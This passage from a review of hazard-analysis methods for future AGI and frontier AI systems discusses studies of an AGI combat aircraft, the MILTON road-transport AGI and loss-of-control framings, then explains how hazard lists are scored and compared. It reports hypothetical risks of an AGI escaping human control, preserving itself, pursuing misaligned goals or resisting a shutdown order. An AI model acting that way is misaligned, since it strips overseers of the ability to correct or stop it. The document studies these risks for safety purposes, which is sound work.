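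The review probably understates how much work existed, because McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, preprints, books and reports, where AI safety researchers publish heavily. But hazard analysts needed a description of a particular AGI doing a particular job, which a longer list of general arguments would not have provided.

Analysts can borrow a specific AGI from fiction. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used Prometheus, a hypothetical AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that all 15 categories of ergonomics methods they considered could contribute to designing such a system, though some methods would need extending. Their aim was to find uses for the methods, not to list hazards, so the result provides little evidence of how well any method would find hazards.

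Using a fictional system lets separate teams work from the same text and compare their results. But a storyteller chooses an AI's abilities to suit the story, and an analyst who borrows the AI also borrows those choices. The analyst may also leave out matters the story omitted, such as maintenance contracts and staff training.

### A combat aircraft run by an AGI

The best-known hazard analysis of a specific AGI concerns an uncrewed combat aircraft. The same eight researchers published it in three stages. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) applied WDA-BN alone. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) reported on using three methods. The full journal article, *When tomorrow comes* (2024), used WDA-BN and EAST-BL.

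The main conclusion of both conference papers was that the most critical risks came from an AGI that performed well rather than poorly, either because it pursued its goals at the expense of other things the system was meant to value, or because it became too intelligent for people to manage. In the 2024 article, Salmon and colleagues grouped the risks into five categories.

Sub-optimal performance risks arise when the AGI does its job badly. Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of these. Goal alignment and super-intelligence risks correspond to the two dangers in the conference papers, and the researchers say conventional safety management has not had to deal with either. Enfeeblement usually means people losing skills or independence because they rely on a machine. The abstract does not define over-control, which could mean restrictions so tight that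 the aircraft cannot do its job, or an aircraft that takes over decisions people should make. These problems need opposite remedies, so anyone who reuses the five categories should first decide which one over-control means.

Salmon and colleagues say that all the categories except sub-optimal performance need new controls. They propose controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system around it.

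Analysts could list risks in the super-intelligence category only if their description of the system allowed its intelligence to grow, or if they already had that possibility in mind. Breaking a link between two tasks, or supposing that one of the system's functions has failed, does not make an AGI more intelligent. The goal alignment category is more closely connected to the method, because values are among the nodes that analysts break in WDA-BN.

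The same people analysed the same imagined aircraft in all three papers, so the papers do not independently confirm one another. Some of these people had also helped to develop the methods. The abstract of the 2024 article does not give a total number of risks or mention any test of reliability or validity. The five categories are best treated as the considered view of one experienced team, and no second team has yet reproduced them.

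### Writing a future road system

The team's companion study, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), explains in much more detail how they write an envisioned world. It describes MILTON, a government-owned AGI that manages road transport in one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, road signs, surveillance systems and other infrastructure, and technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitor it. MILTON's goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance.

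The researchers developed this description in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which present-day road management functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they built a hierarchy of the future system's purposes, functions and objects, and discussed the system's likely consequences. They started from an existing model of who controls what in Australian road transport, and also drew on published research and their own experience.

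Six of the researchers then met in person for two days and turned the description into the three networks that EAST-BL requires. They linked two tasks if people would do them together or in sequence, or if one influenced or depended on the other. The two remaining researchers reviewed the networks and suggested changes. The original six then reviewed them separately and revised them until everyone agreed. Breaking the links between tasks and between the system's members produced 363 risks.

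Most of these threatened one of MILTON's four goals, but the researchers also found three kinds of risk outside those goals: MILTON could remove itself from human control, mismanage public relations or try to preserve itself. The public relations risk can be traced to the researchers' description of the system, which listed "manage public relations" as one of its tasks and linked it from the task of monitoring the roads. A team that left public relations to a government press office might never have thought of this risk.

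The risk that MILTON escapes human control has a different origin. The researchers used their own 2021 review as a source for the networks, and it already had a category for AGIs that remove themselves from their owners' control. They also wrote down possible consequences while inventing MILTON and used these notes in the risk assessment. This is a sensible way to avoid forgetting things, but it means that finding the escape risk again is weak evidence that the earlier literature was right about it.

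A simplification in one of the networks strongly affected what the team could find. The network of people, organisations and machines included only their links with MILTON, and not links between the others, such as those between drivers and self-driving cars or between the government and drivers. If MILTON had 20 other members in its network, there would be 20 links with MILTON and up to 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 among the others. The choice is reasonable, because the researchers were interested in MILTON and needed to keep the analysis manageable. But suppose a self-driving car fails to warn a pedestrian because both expect MILTON to handle the situation. The network did not include the link between the car and the pedestrian, so an analyst could reach this hazard only indirectly.

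The risks also depend on the assumed date. The researchers chose 2050 to fit the predictions they used, which put AGI between 2040 and 2070, and assumed that people would still be driving some conventional cars. If an AGI took over the roads much earlier, it would have fewer self-driving vehicles to command and many more human drivers to persuade. Some of the 363 risks would shrink and others would grow, even if the AGI were as described.

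Working towards consensus also makes reliability harder to judge, because the six researchers produced one agreed set of networks and readers cannot tell whether they would have drawn similar ones alone. Group discussion can correct mistakes and bring in knowledge that one person lacks, but each researcher could have sketched a network privately first. The team could then have measured their agreement before the discussion, with little extra work.

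### Reconstructing a typical AI company

Analysts of frontier AI have less to invent, because the companies and many of their systems already exist. Carlucci and colleagues based their generic AI company on published safety frameworks, documents that companies release with their models, risk reports, law and research. They listed the sources behind each assumption about the company's safeguards. Some safeguards came directly from public documents, and others were assumptions they considered reasonable. They did not claim that any particular company works exactly as they described.

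The analysts who used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to check the written concept recorded missing information as missing and did not invent an answer. They then compared their derived requirements with other evidence and marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown. The MILTON team could not do the same for most of their description, because every detail of a road system in 2050 is unknown. They could still have marked which details came from today's road system and which were guesses.

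Carlucci and colleagues found enough public information to draw a plausible control diagram and identify hazards, though they had worried there would be too little. They could not confirm that those hazards occur in practice, because that would have required operational data that only the companies hold, such as records of how people's work changes over months. They also kept the description general to make it manageable and covered only some of the unsafe commands that a full analysis would include.

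Their conclusions about method are correspondingly modest, and they called their analysis "one defensible application" of each method. They also reported the FRAM patterns they discarded, which is useful because an analyst studying a company with different safeguards would need to reconsider the pattern they rejected as unrealistic.

A company could use the same procedures with its own diagrams and data, as the researchers suggest. Comparing its hazard list with the public version would also show how much the system description had affected which hazards were found. If the company's analysts kept most of the public version's hazards, reconstructing a system from public documents would look like a reasonable substitute for access, but if they replaced most of them, outsiders' lists would deserve much less weight.

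A general description can also represent a class of systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyzed a simple arrangement in which one controller directs one process, and considered only the period when the system is operating. They wrote prompts for each part of the arrangement, including the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, and the sensors that supply its information. The prompts concern characteristics of AI that could lead to a loss of control. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

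Barrett and colleagues say they did not fully address systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself or changes its own training, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. They call the framework's use for AGI an open question on which there can be no evidence yet. Many descriptions of AGI include at least one of these features, so an analyst of AGI should treat their prompts as a starting point. Sean Fillingham worked on both this study and the one by Carlucci and colleagues, so any similarity between their results is not fully independent evidence.

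Even the phrase "loss of control" can lead analysts to describe different systems. Barrett and colleagues quote two definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. If staff lost control of an AI agent on Monday and regained it on Tuesday using a procedure they already had, this would count as loss of control under the code's definition but probably not under the report's. Some researchers also treat loss of control as a harm in itself (a loss in STPA), while others treat it as a state that can lead to harm (a hazard). Analysts need to choose one meaning before they draw anything.

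### Checking the list against rival descriptions

Since several futures are possible, analysts can write two or three descriptions of the same future system, analyse each with the same method, and separate the hazards that appear every time from those that depend on the description. They cannot make this distinction from a single analysis. The approach follows from the envisioned-world problem and takes fairly little effort, but it is not an established procedure with a record of success.

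The first step is to mark each statement in the original description as known, borrowed from a present-day system, or guessed. The rival descriptions should vary the guesses. Four yes-or-no guesses already allow 2⁴ = 16 descriptions, which is too many to analyse, so it makes sense to choose a few that differ in several ways at once. These should be about equally detailed, because a longer description will tend to produce a longer list of hazards.

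For the AI-run electricity grid, an analyst might write these three:

- **National controller:** One AGI sends commands directly to every power station. It does not learn after installation, but it can revise the grid's operating limits.
- **Regional controllers:** Six companies each use an AGI from a different supplier to run one region and buy spare power from the others. Engineers set the operating limits, and the AGIs do not learn after installation.
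- **National adviser:** One AGI recommends what to do, and staff send every command. Engineers set the operating limits, and the supplier retrains the AGI every month.

The analyst applies STPA to each description and, to keep the example short, records only hazards, not their causes.

| Hazard | National controller | Regional controllers | National adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid has too little reserve to cover the loss of its largest power station | Yes | Yes | Yes |
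| The AGI treats a damaged power line as working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff cannot run the grid without the AGI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every region is relying on the same wrong demand forecast | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two regions are counting on the same spare power station | No | Yes | No |
| The grid is using operating limits that no engineer has approved | Yes | No | No |
| The grid is using a version of the AGI that nobody has tested on it | No | No | Yes |

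The three analyses list five, four and four hazards, for a total of seven different hazards. Only two appear on all three lists. An analyst who had written only the first description would have missed two of the seven, and could not have known that two of the five they found depended on having a single AGI or on letting it set its own limits.

Some of the "No" entries may be oversights. Students who analysed the same vending machine more than once agreed only moderately with their own earlier lists, so a hazard can drop off the list even when the description stays the same. The analyst should therefore recheck whether each hazard marked "No" could occur. This takes only eight short checks, because 13 of the table's 21 entries are already "Yes". In the adviser version, for instance, staff send every command themselves, but after years of following recommendations they may no longer be able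 to plan a day's supply alone. With that entry changed to "Yes", three hazards appear under every description.

With more time, the analyst could also analyse one description twice, some weeks apart. If the two resulting lists differ as much as the lists for different descriptions, most of the variation probably comes from the analyst. Comparing the rival descriptions would then be of little use until the analysis became more consistent.

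Surviving hazards are the safest to act on early, because the designers will probably face them whichever version they build, but they aren't necessarily the most serious. Too little reserve and a damaged line are already dangers on today's grids, and they survive partly because they have so little to do with AGI. Hazards that are new with AGI will often depend on particular abilities, so discarding every hazard that didn't survive could remove the ones that prompted the analysis.

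It is better to keep those hazards on a separate list, each with its condition. The last row of the table becomes "If the supplier retrains the AGI after installation, the grid may use a version that nobody has tested on it." The buyer can then forbid retraining or insist on a test before each new version goes into use. As the design is settled, some conditions will turn out to be false, and the analyst can drop the hazards that depend on them and record why.

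Comparing rival descriptions does not reveal an assumption that they all share. In each version of the grid, the AGI stops when staff order it to, so none of the lists includes a state in which staff have ordered a shutdown and the AGI is still influencing the power stations. An analyst who thinks of this can write a fourth description without the assumption. The team is more likely to find such gaps if someone outside it writes at least one of the descriptions, preferably someone who disagrees with the team about what a future AGI will be like.

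## Scoring one hazard list against another

The three lists for the electricity grid were easy to compare because one analyst had written them all, using the same words for the same hazard. Lists by different people take more work to compare because someone has to decide which items match, count them and turn the counts into a score. Choices at each step can change the score considerably, even if both lists stay the same.

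### Scoring a list against a benchmark

Researchers usually treat an expert's list as the correct answer and call it the benchmark. If the method divides the system into cells, each cell falls into one of four groups. A hit is a benchmark hazard the analyst listed, and a miss is one the analyst left out. A false alarm is an item the analyst listed but the expert did not. A correct rejection is a cell both left blank. This scheme comes from signal detection theory. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used it to test STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*.

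Suppose a method gives 200 candidate cells and the benchmark has hazards in 40 of them. An analyst lists 50 items, 24 of which are in the benchmark.

| | In the benchmark | Not in the benchmark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst listed it | 24 hits | 26 false alarms | 50 |
| Analyst left it out | 16 misses | 134 correct rejections | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Two rates follow from the columns:

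- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 24 / 40 = 0.60
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 26 / 160 = 0.16

The false alarm rate is the share of the benchmark's blank cells that the analyst filled in, not the share of the analyst's list that was wrong. In this example the rate is 0.16, although 26 of the analyst's 50 items were false alarms. Precision, the share of listed items that are correct, is 24 / 50 = 0.48.

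An analyst could get a perfect hit rate by filling in every cell, so researchers often combine the two rates. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, use the sensitivity index:

- Sensitivity index = [hit rate + (1 − false alarm rate)] / 2 = (0.60 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.72

A perfect list scores 1. Picking cells at random scores about 0.5, because the hit and false alarm rates will be roughly equal. Filling in every cell or leaving every cell blank scores exactly 0.5. The analyst's 0.72 is therefore a little less than halfway between random guessing and a perfect score.

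The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts. With *H* for hits, *M* for misses, *F* for false alarms and *C* for correct rejections, it is:

- Matthews coefficient = (*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) / √[(*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)]

The four brackets under the square root are the row and column totals of the table. For this analyst, the result is (24 × 134 − 26 × 16) / √(50 × 40 × 160 × 150) = 2,800 / 6,928 = 0.40. A coefficient of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative value means the analyst tended to pick the wrong cells. Both 0.72 and 0.40 describe the same list, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which score each one used.

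Neither the sensitivity index nor the Matthews coefficient works for an analyst who leaves no slot blank. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA in which an AI model filled in all 156 slots for unsafe commands and marked none as inapplicable. If a benchmark had hazards in only some of those slots, this analysis would get a sensitivity index of 0.5 however good its entries were, and calculating its Matthews coefficient would require dividing by zero.

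### How blank cells change the score

Now suppose the expert and the analyst write the same lists as before, but the method gives 1,000 candidate cells instead of 200. Both leave the extra 800 cells blank, so correct rejections rise from 134 to 934.

| Score | 200 cells | 1,000 cells | Limit as cells are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
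| False alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Sensitivity index | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The analyst has found no extra hazards, yet the sensitivity index and the Matthews coefficient have both risen. This matters because not every system has a definite number of cells. The hospital rota could have 90 or 180 cells under Net-HARMS, depending on the analyst's choices, and STPA scenarios and brainstormed lists have no grid. An open-ended list has no natural count of correct rejections, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

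The count can even change within one study. Harris and colleagues compared predicted pilot errors with errors that pilots had reported. The four counts add up to 373 for most individual analysts, but to 240 in the table that pools all the analysts. Each analyst had between 27 and 116 false alarms, while the pooled table has four. Merging lists cannot remove an item that somebody listed, so the counts in the two tables must be of different things, and their sensitivity scores are not directly comparable.

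People who test image-recognition software have the same difficulty, because the software could have drawn a practically unlimited number of boxes around nothing. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that as correct rejections increase, the Matthews coefficient approaches the square root of precision times hit rate, which is √(0.48 × 0.60) = 0.54 in this example. Ecologists had already noticed this problem when measuring how often two species occur together. A comparison of two meadow flowers shouldn't change because someone adds swamps and city streets to the survey.

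With a large number of blank cells, the sensitivity index also penalizes false alarms too little. Suppose the analyst facing 1,000 cells lists 120 items instead of 50, still with 24 hits. Four-fifths of the list is now false alarms, but the false alarm rate is only 96 / 960 = 0.10, and the index falls only from 0.79 to 0.75. The Matthews coefficient falls much further, from 0.52 to 0.30. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) identifies this weakness in "balanced accuracy", which is another name for the sensitivity index.

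For an open-ended list, hit rate and precision are the safest measures to report because neither depends on blank cells. Researchers who prefer a combined score should publish all four counts and explain how they counted the cells, so that readers can recalculate the score.

### Comparing two lists without a benchmark

Often there is no reason to treat either list as the correct one. The simplest comparison is then percentage overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If we treat the expert in the example as a second analyst, the overlap is 24 / (24 + 26 + 16) = 24 / 66, or 36%. The number of blank cells doesn't affect this figure. With more than two analysts, researchers usually calculate the overlap for every pair and take the average.

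When two lists differ in length, their overlap cannot reach 100%. If one analyst lists 10 hazards and another lists the same 10 plus 40 more, the overlap is only 20%, even though they agree on every hazard in the shorter list. Overlap also includes chance matches. If two people filled in 50 and 40 of the 200 cells at random, they would share about ten, for an overlap of around 13%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula:

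- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cells on which the two analysts made the same choice, including those both left blank, which here is (24 + 134) / 200 = 0.79. Chance agreement depends on how many cells each analyst filled. One filled a quarter of the cells and the other a fifth, so by chance both would fill 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of them and leave 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 blank. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and kappa is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.40. As with the Matthews coefficient, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

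Kappa has the same problem with blank cells. With 1,000 cells it rises to 0.51, and the agreement would then count as "moderate" instead of "fair" on a widely used scale. James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, recommend kappa for sorting a fixed set of items and overlap for discovering new ones. In one of their examples, two evaluators looked for problems in a piece of software. One found 14 and the other found 17. They had 10 of the 21 distinct problems in common, an overlap of 48%. The number of problems both missed is unknown. Entering zero for it would produce a kappa of −0.32, which would suggest systematic disagreement even though nearly half of their findings matched.

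Small lists also leave a lot of uncertainty in the agreement score. Lewis and Sauro give an example in which two people each make 50 yes-or-no judgements and reach a kappa of 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.86. A second pair of analysts with a kappa of 0.45 might therefore be no less consistent.

### Deciding when two hazards are the same

All these formulas can be applied only after someone has matched the items. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, show how much depends on the matching. They ran two workshops on a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group listed 72 risks using a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other listed 61 by answering structured "what if" questions.

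Two of the researchers independently judged which risks were on both lists, and their first judgements agreed with a kappa of only 0.48. Some pairs were easy to match, such as failing to "identify need for" and failing to "consider" a physical examination. Others were harder to judge, as when one group wrote that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs and the other wrote that they might be unaware of any special requirements. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion. The overlap is about 14% if only full matches count, and about 28% if partial matches count as full ones.

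They also found single risks that corresponded to several on the other list, which happens whenever analysts work at different levels of detail. Suppose an expert lists five hazards for the hospital rota, including "a ward has fewer qualified nurses than its patients need" and "a nurse works without the minimum rest". An analyst lists the same rest hazard and three problems with replacements: nobody calls one, the call goes out too late, or the replacement goes to the wrong ward. Under a strict rule, the lists share one of eight distinct hazards, an overlap of 13%. If the scorer treats the three replacement problems as versions of the short-staffed ward, the lists share two of five, or 40%.

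Extra detail can also raise the score. Suppose two lists share one hazard and each has one more that the other lacks. They share one item out of three, an overlap of 33%. If both authors split the shared hazard into the same four causes, the lists share four items out of six, and the overlap rises to 67%.

A common grid helps if both analysts work from the same diagram, because the scorer can check whether they filled in the same cell. But two different hazards can belong in one cell. When the hospital's scheduler calls in a replacement nurse, that nurse may have just finished a night shift, or may leave another ward short-staffed. Both hazards go under "given" in the STPA table. A scorer who compares only filled cells would count them as a match, although they need different remedies.

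Software usability researchers have studied matching more closely. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbaek and Frokjaer (2008) had 52 novices match the same set of problems, each using one of four techniques, such as grouping problems that had similar solutions. The techniques produced different numbers of groups and put different problems together. In another experiment, they compared matching by individuals, teams and ten independent experts. Agreement between evaluators came out similar, but the matchers disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. So two scorers can report nearly the same overlap without having matched the same items. Hornbaek and Frokjaer suggest not assuming that a correct matching exists.

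Published agreement scores rarely come with a rule for deciding when two descriptions count as the same problem. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 agreement figures and found only one study that defined such a rule. Anyone scoring hazard lists can do better with little effort by writing the rule before seeing the lists, having two people apply it separately, and publishing the overlap under both a strict and a lenient version.

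### When the benchmark is wrong

A benchmark is a list written by an expert, and experts overlook hazards. If the analyst finds a hazard that the expert missed, the scorer records it as a false alarm. *The evaluator effect (2003)*, a review of eleven studies of software evaluation, calls it "highly questionable" to treat one evaluator's findings from a user test as authoritative.

The analyst in the earlier example had 24 hits and 26 false alarms among 200 cells. Suppose everything in the benchmark is real, and ten of the false alarms are also real hazards, which the expert missed. The system then has at least 50 hazards, of which the analyst found 34 and the expert 40. If there are no others, the analyst's true hit rate is 0.68 instead of the reported 0.60, and the Matthews coefficient is 0.57 instead of 0.40. If there are another 25 that neither of them noticed, the analyst found only 34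 of 75, a hit rate of 0.45, but the scorer would still report 0.60.

Benchmarks based on real events also have gaps. Harris and colleagues built theirs from the answers of 46 pilots, and they describe the four false alarms in their pooled table as errors that no pilot had yet reported. If one more pilot had answered, a false alarm might have become a hit. The problem remains when AI models do the analysis. *SAFARI* (2026) tests them on hazard analyses from industry, still using what human engineers wrote as the reference.

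For an existing system, researchers can reduce the problem by sending every false alarm back to the expert without saying who proposed it. The expert can ask the staff, inspect the equipment or try the procedure, and then correct the benchmark. Publishing the scores from before and after this review would show how much the original benchmark left out.

The expert has no AGI to inspect. They can reject an item that contradicts the written description, such as a hazard caused by retraining when the description rules out retraining, but most other decisions about false alarms would be their own further guesses. The score then measures how closely the analyst agrees with the expert. This is a kind of reliability, not validity, so an analyst who thought of a new and real danger would lose marks for it.

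The choice of benchmark is also arbitrary. If the analyst's list is the benchmark, the expert has a hit rate of 24 / 50 = 0.48 and a sensitivity index of 0.69. The Matthews coefficient, kappa and overlap are the same whichever list is the benchmark, so they suit this situation better.

The expert may still know parts of the future system well. Someone who has run an electricity grid can judge hazards involving power lines and reserve capacity, even with no experience of an AGI. Suppose 25 of the 40 benchmark hazards concern today's equipment and 15 concern the AGI's abilities, and the analyst lists 20 of the first group and 4 of the second. The overall hit rate is 0.60, but it is 0.80 for the equipment and 0.27 for the AGI. The equipment score is reasonable evidence that the analyst understands grids, but the AGI score shows only that the analyst and the expert imagine AGI differently, not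 which of them is right.

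## Do analysts, teams and methods produce the same list?

Hazard lists for the same system usually overlap only partly, whether one analyst repeats the work, two teams do it in parallel, or analysts use different methods. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, a chemical store and a road crash. Analysts could learn about those systems from documents, site visits or their own jobs, so lists for an AGI would probably overlap less.

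### One analyst on two occasions

The most relevant test is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022). It covered Net-HARMS and two methods that other studies have applied to AI, STPA and EAST-BL. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers checked whether participants identified the same risks both times and whether those risks matched an expert benchmark.

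Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, so a buyer can't count on any of them to produce a dependable list. STPA produced the most risks, but none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. The methods may still differ in quality, because a test with few participants can easily miss a real difference.

A related study treats a Matthews coefficient of 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. On that scale, the analyst in the earlier 200-cell example, who scored 0.40, fits the description "weak to moderate". If one person had made both lists in that example a few weeks apart, that person would have left out 16 of the 40 hazards on the first list and added 26 new ones.

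Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) gave Net-HARMS the same grade when they tested it alone in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so the matching grades add little evidence. In both papers, they recommend that analysts keep using the methods while researchers improve them. That is reasonable if the alternative is an unstructured discussion, which might be no more repeatable.

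*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) shows in more detail where results are inconsistent. It covers three methods for explaining past accidents. Two are closely related to methods for predicting hazards. STAMP-CAST uses the same kind of control diagram as STPA, and AcciNet starts from a network of tasks, as Net-HARMS does. With the third, AcciMap, the analyst sorts the factors behind an accident into levels, from government down to equipment, and draws lines between related factors.

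Thirty people who worked in safety or ergonomics analysed the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They received training in each method, practised on a ferry disaster, and then worked alone for an hour per method under exam conditions. Four weeks later they repeated the whole day. The researchers also took ten participants with at least five years' experience and compared their analyses with one another.

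The task was much easier than a real hazard analysis. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, 37 of them for AcciMap and 17 for STAMP-CAST, as well as a finished control diagram and task network. Nobody had to notice a factor or decide what the system contained. Participants only had to decide where each factor belonged and then either classify it or link it to others. These are their Matthews coefficients:

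| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With STAMP-CAST, two people's analyses agreed about as closely as one person's two analyses done a month apart, so differences in career can't explain much of the disagreement between people. Much of it seems to come from inconsistency within each person, although some may come from learning, since participants repeated the training before their second attempt. With AcciMap and AcciNet, agreement between people was about a third lower than agreement between one person's two attempts, so differences between people seem to have added to the disagreement.

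Participants were most consistent when they placed factors on AcciMap's levels, repeating about three-quarters of their own placements on average. They were least consistent when they drew lines between related factors. The average hit rate for these lines was 0.36 for the same person, and the median was 0.27 for different people. Only four of the thirty participants reproduced their own lines with moderate to high consistency.

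This matters because systems methods are meant to improve on FMEA mainly by finding harm that arises from interactions. If analysts are as inconsistent about interactions when they predict hazards as when they analyse accidents, the emergent risks in a Net-HARMS list will be its least repeatable part. This is an inference from accident analysis, which researchers could check by scoring the two passes of Net-HARMS separately.

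### Two hospital teams

Teams might agree with each other more than individuals do, because team members can correct one another's slips. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this at two English teaching hospitals run by the same trust. Fourteen staff formed two teams of seven, based on when they could attend. Each team included a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse.

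Both teams used FMEA to analyse how the hospitals give adults vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can harm the kidneys or hearing. Shebl gave both teams the same first and last steps of the process, and each team held four 90-minute meetings. They drew similar maps of the process, one with eight main steps and the other with ten. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

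Readers may see this result reported as 17%, which is the 17 shared failures divided by the 100 entries in the two lists combined. Percentage overlap, which counts each distinct failure once, is about 20%. About a third of the failures on each team's list were also on the other's.

The 20% figure overstates the agreement, because some of the matches were loose. One team wrote that staff might not check a patient's laboratory cultures before starting treatment. The other wrote that staff might not send a sample for culture at all. Shebl counted these as one shared failure, but a hospital would need different remedies for them.

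The two teams drew similar maps, and both described side effects, failed treatment and delays as the main effects. They disagreed about the specific failures that connect a step to its effect, and about why those failures happen. Of the 43 different causes they named, only ten were named by both teams, including lack of time and lack of knowledge. Two teams analysing an AGI might similarly agree that people could lose control of it, but give very different accounts of how.

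If all the distinct failures could happen, each team missed at least thirty or so. The teams also disagreed about priorities, and their top-five lists had nothing in common. One gave "wrong patient identified" a risk score of 12, while the other gave the equivalent failure 168. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* describes milder disagreement at a Sri Lankan hospital, where two teams sometimes gave the same failure different scores.

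Two teams are a very small sample, and another pair might have shared 10 failures or 30. Still, the conditions were favourable, because the team members worked in the hospitals they were analysing and the process was routine.

### Seven teams at an ammonia store

The European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, compared more teams on a more dangerous system. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven expert teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia store. The store, supplied by ships, trucks and a pipeline, held up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one tank and 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones.

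The coordinators tried to remove every difference except the analysts. They gave all the teams the same documents, arranged a site visit and circulated answers to questions. The teams agreed on common assumptions and a common reporting format. The coordinators also fixed the system boundary, for instance by including only the last section of the pipeline, and left out detailed study of human and managerial factors.

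The teams still looked for hazards in many different ways. Some worked back from an accident to the events that could combine to cause it, while others used HAZOP or similar methods to work forward from deviations and failures. The teams that ranked hazards by probability broadly agreed on the order, even though their frequency estimates differed greatly. Deterministic rankings, which don't rely on probabilities, could lead to completely different conclusions. Agreement within one group of teams may therefore partly reflect a shared approach, and a buyer who hired only teams from that group would overestimate how much analysts agree.

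Lauridsen and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about facts that nobody knows from "operational" uncertainty, which comes from analysts' own choices. They also cite an earlier European exercise in which each team estimated the error in its own figures, and these error ranges were much narrower than the spread of figures across teams. Someone who commissions a single analysis sees only that team's range and can't tell how much another team's answer would have differed.

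### Evaluators who can use the finished product

Software usability researchers use the term "evaluator effect" for the tendency of evaluators to find different problems in the same software. In the studies that Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed in 2003, average agreement between any two people evaluating the same software with the same method ranged from 5% to 65%. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed much of the effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem.

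Usability problems are usually less serious than hazards, and people may list them less carefully. But these evaluators could use the software or watch other people use it, and they still disagreed. The lack of an AGI to examine therefore can't be the only reason analysts of AGI would disagree.

### Different methods on the same system

The evaluator effect also makes it hard to compare methods. Guidance from the University of York on robots and autonomous systems in health care concludes that no such comparison can avoid confounding. If different people use each method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the person. If the same people use both, they bring what they learned from the first into the second.

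The comparison of two London workshops by Potts and colleagues can't separate the effect of method from the effect of team, because each group used a different method. The two groups' lists overlapped by only 14% to 28%, but the lists from Shebl's two teams, which used the same method, overlapped by only about 20%. The processes and matching rules differed between the studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that changing the method as well as the team adds much disagreement.

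*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, compared Net-HARMS, EAST-BL, FRAM and STPA on a hypothetical system, so it is unusually close to the situation with AGI. Four analysts used one method each, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark. STPA had the highest hit rate and Matthews coefficient, and the second-lowest false alarm rate.

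Each method had only one analyst, though, so the best result may have come from the best analyst rather than the best method. With several analysts per method, the researchers could have compared the differences between methods with the differences between people using the same method. Hulme and colleagues did test groups of people and found no significant difference between methods. STPA's lead in the smaller comparison is therefore only a slight reason to prefer it.

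A study of the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster suggests that the choice of method sometimes matters more than the choice of analyst. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* recounts how Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four independent analyses of the disaster. Analysts using STAMP-CAST had 65% of their causes in common and those using AcciMap had 38%, while overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. Four analyses are too few to settle the matter. STAMP-CAST also focuses on failures of control and feedback, while AcciMap can include almost any contributing factor. Some of the low overlap may therefore come from analysts describing the same cause in different ways.

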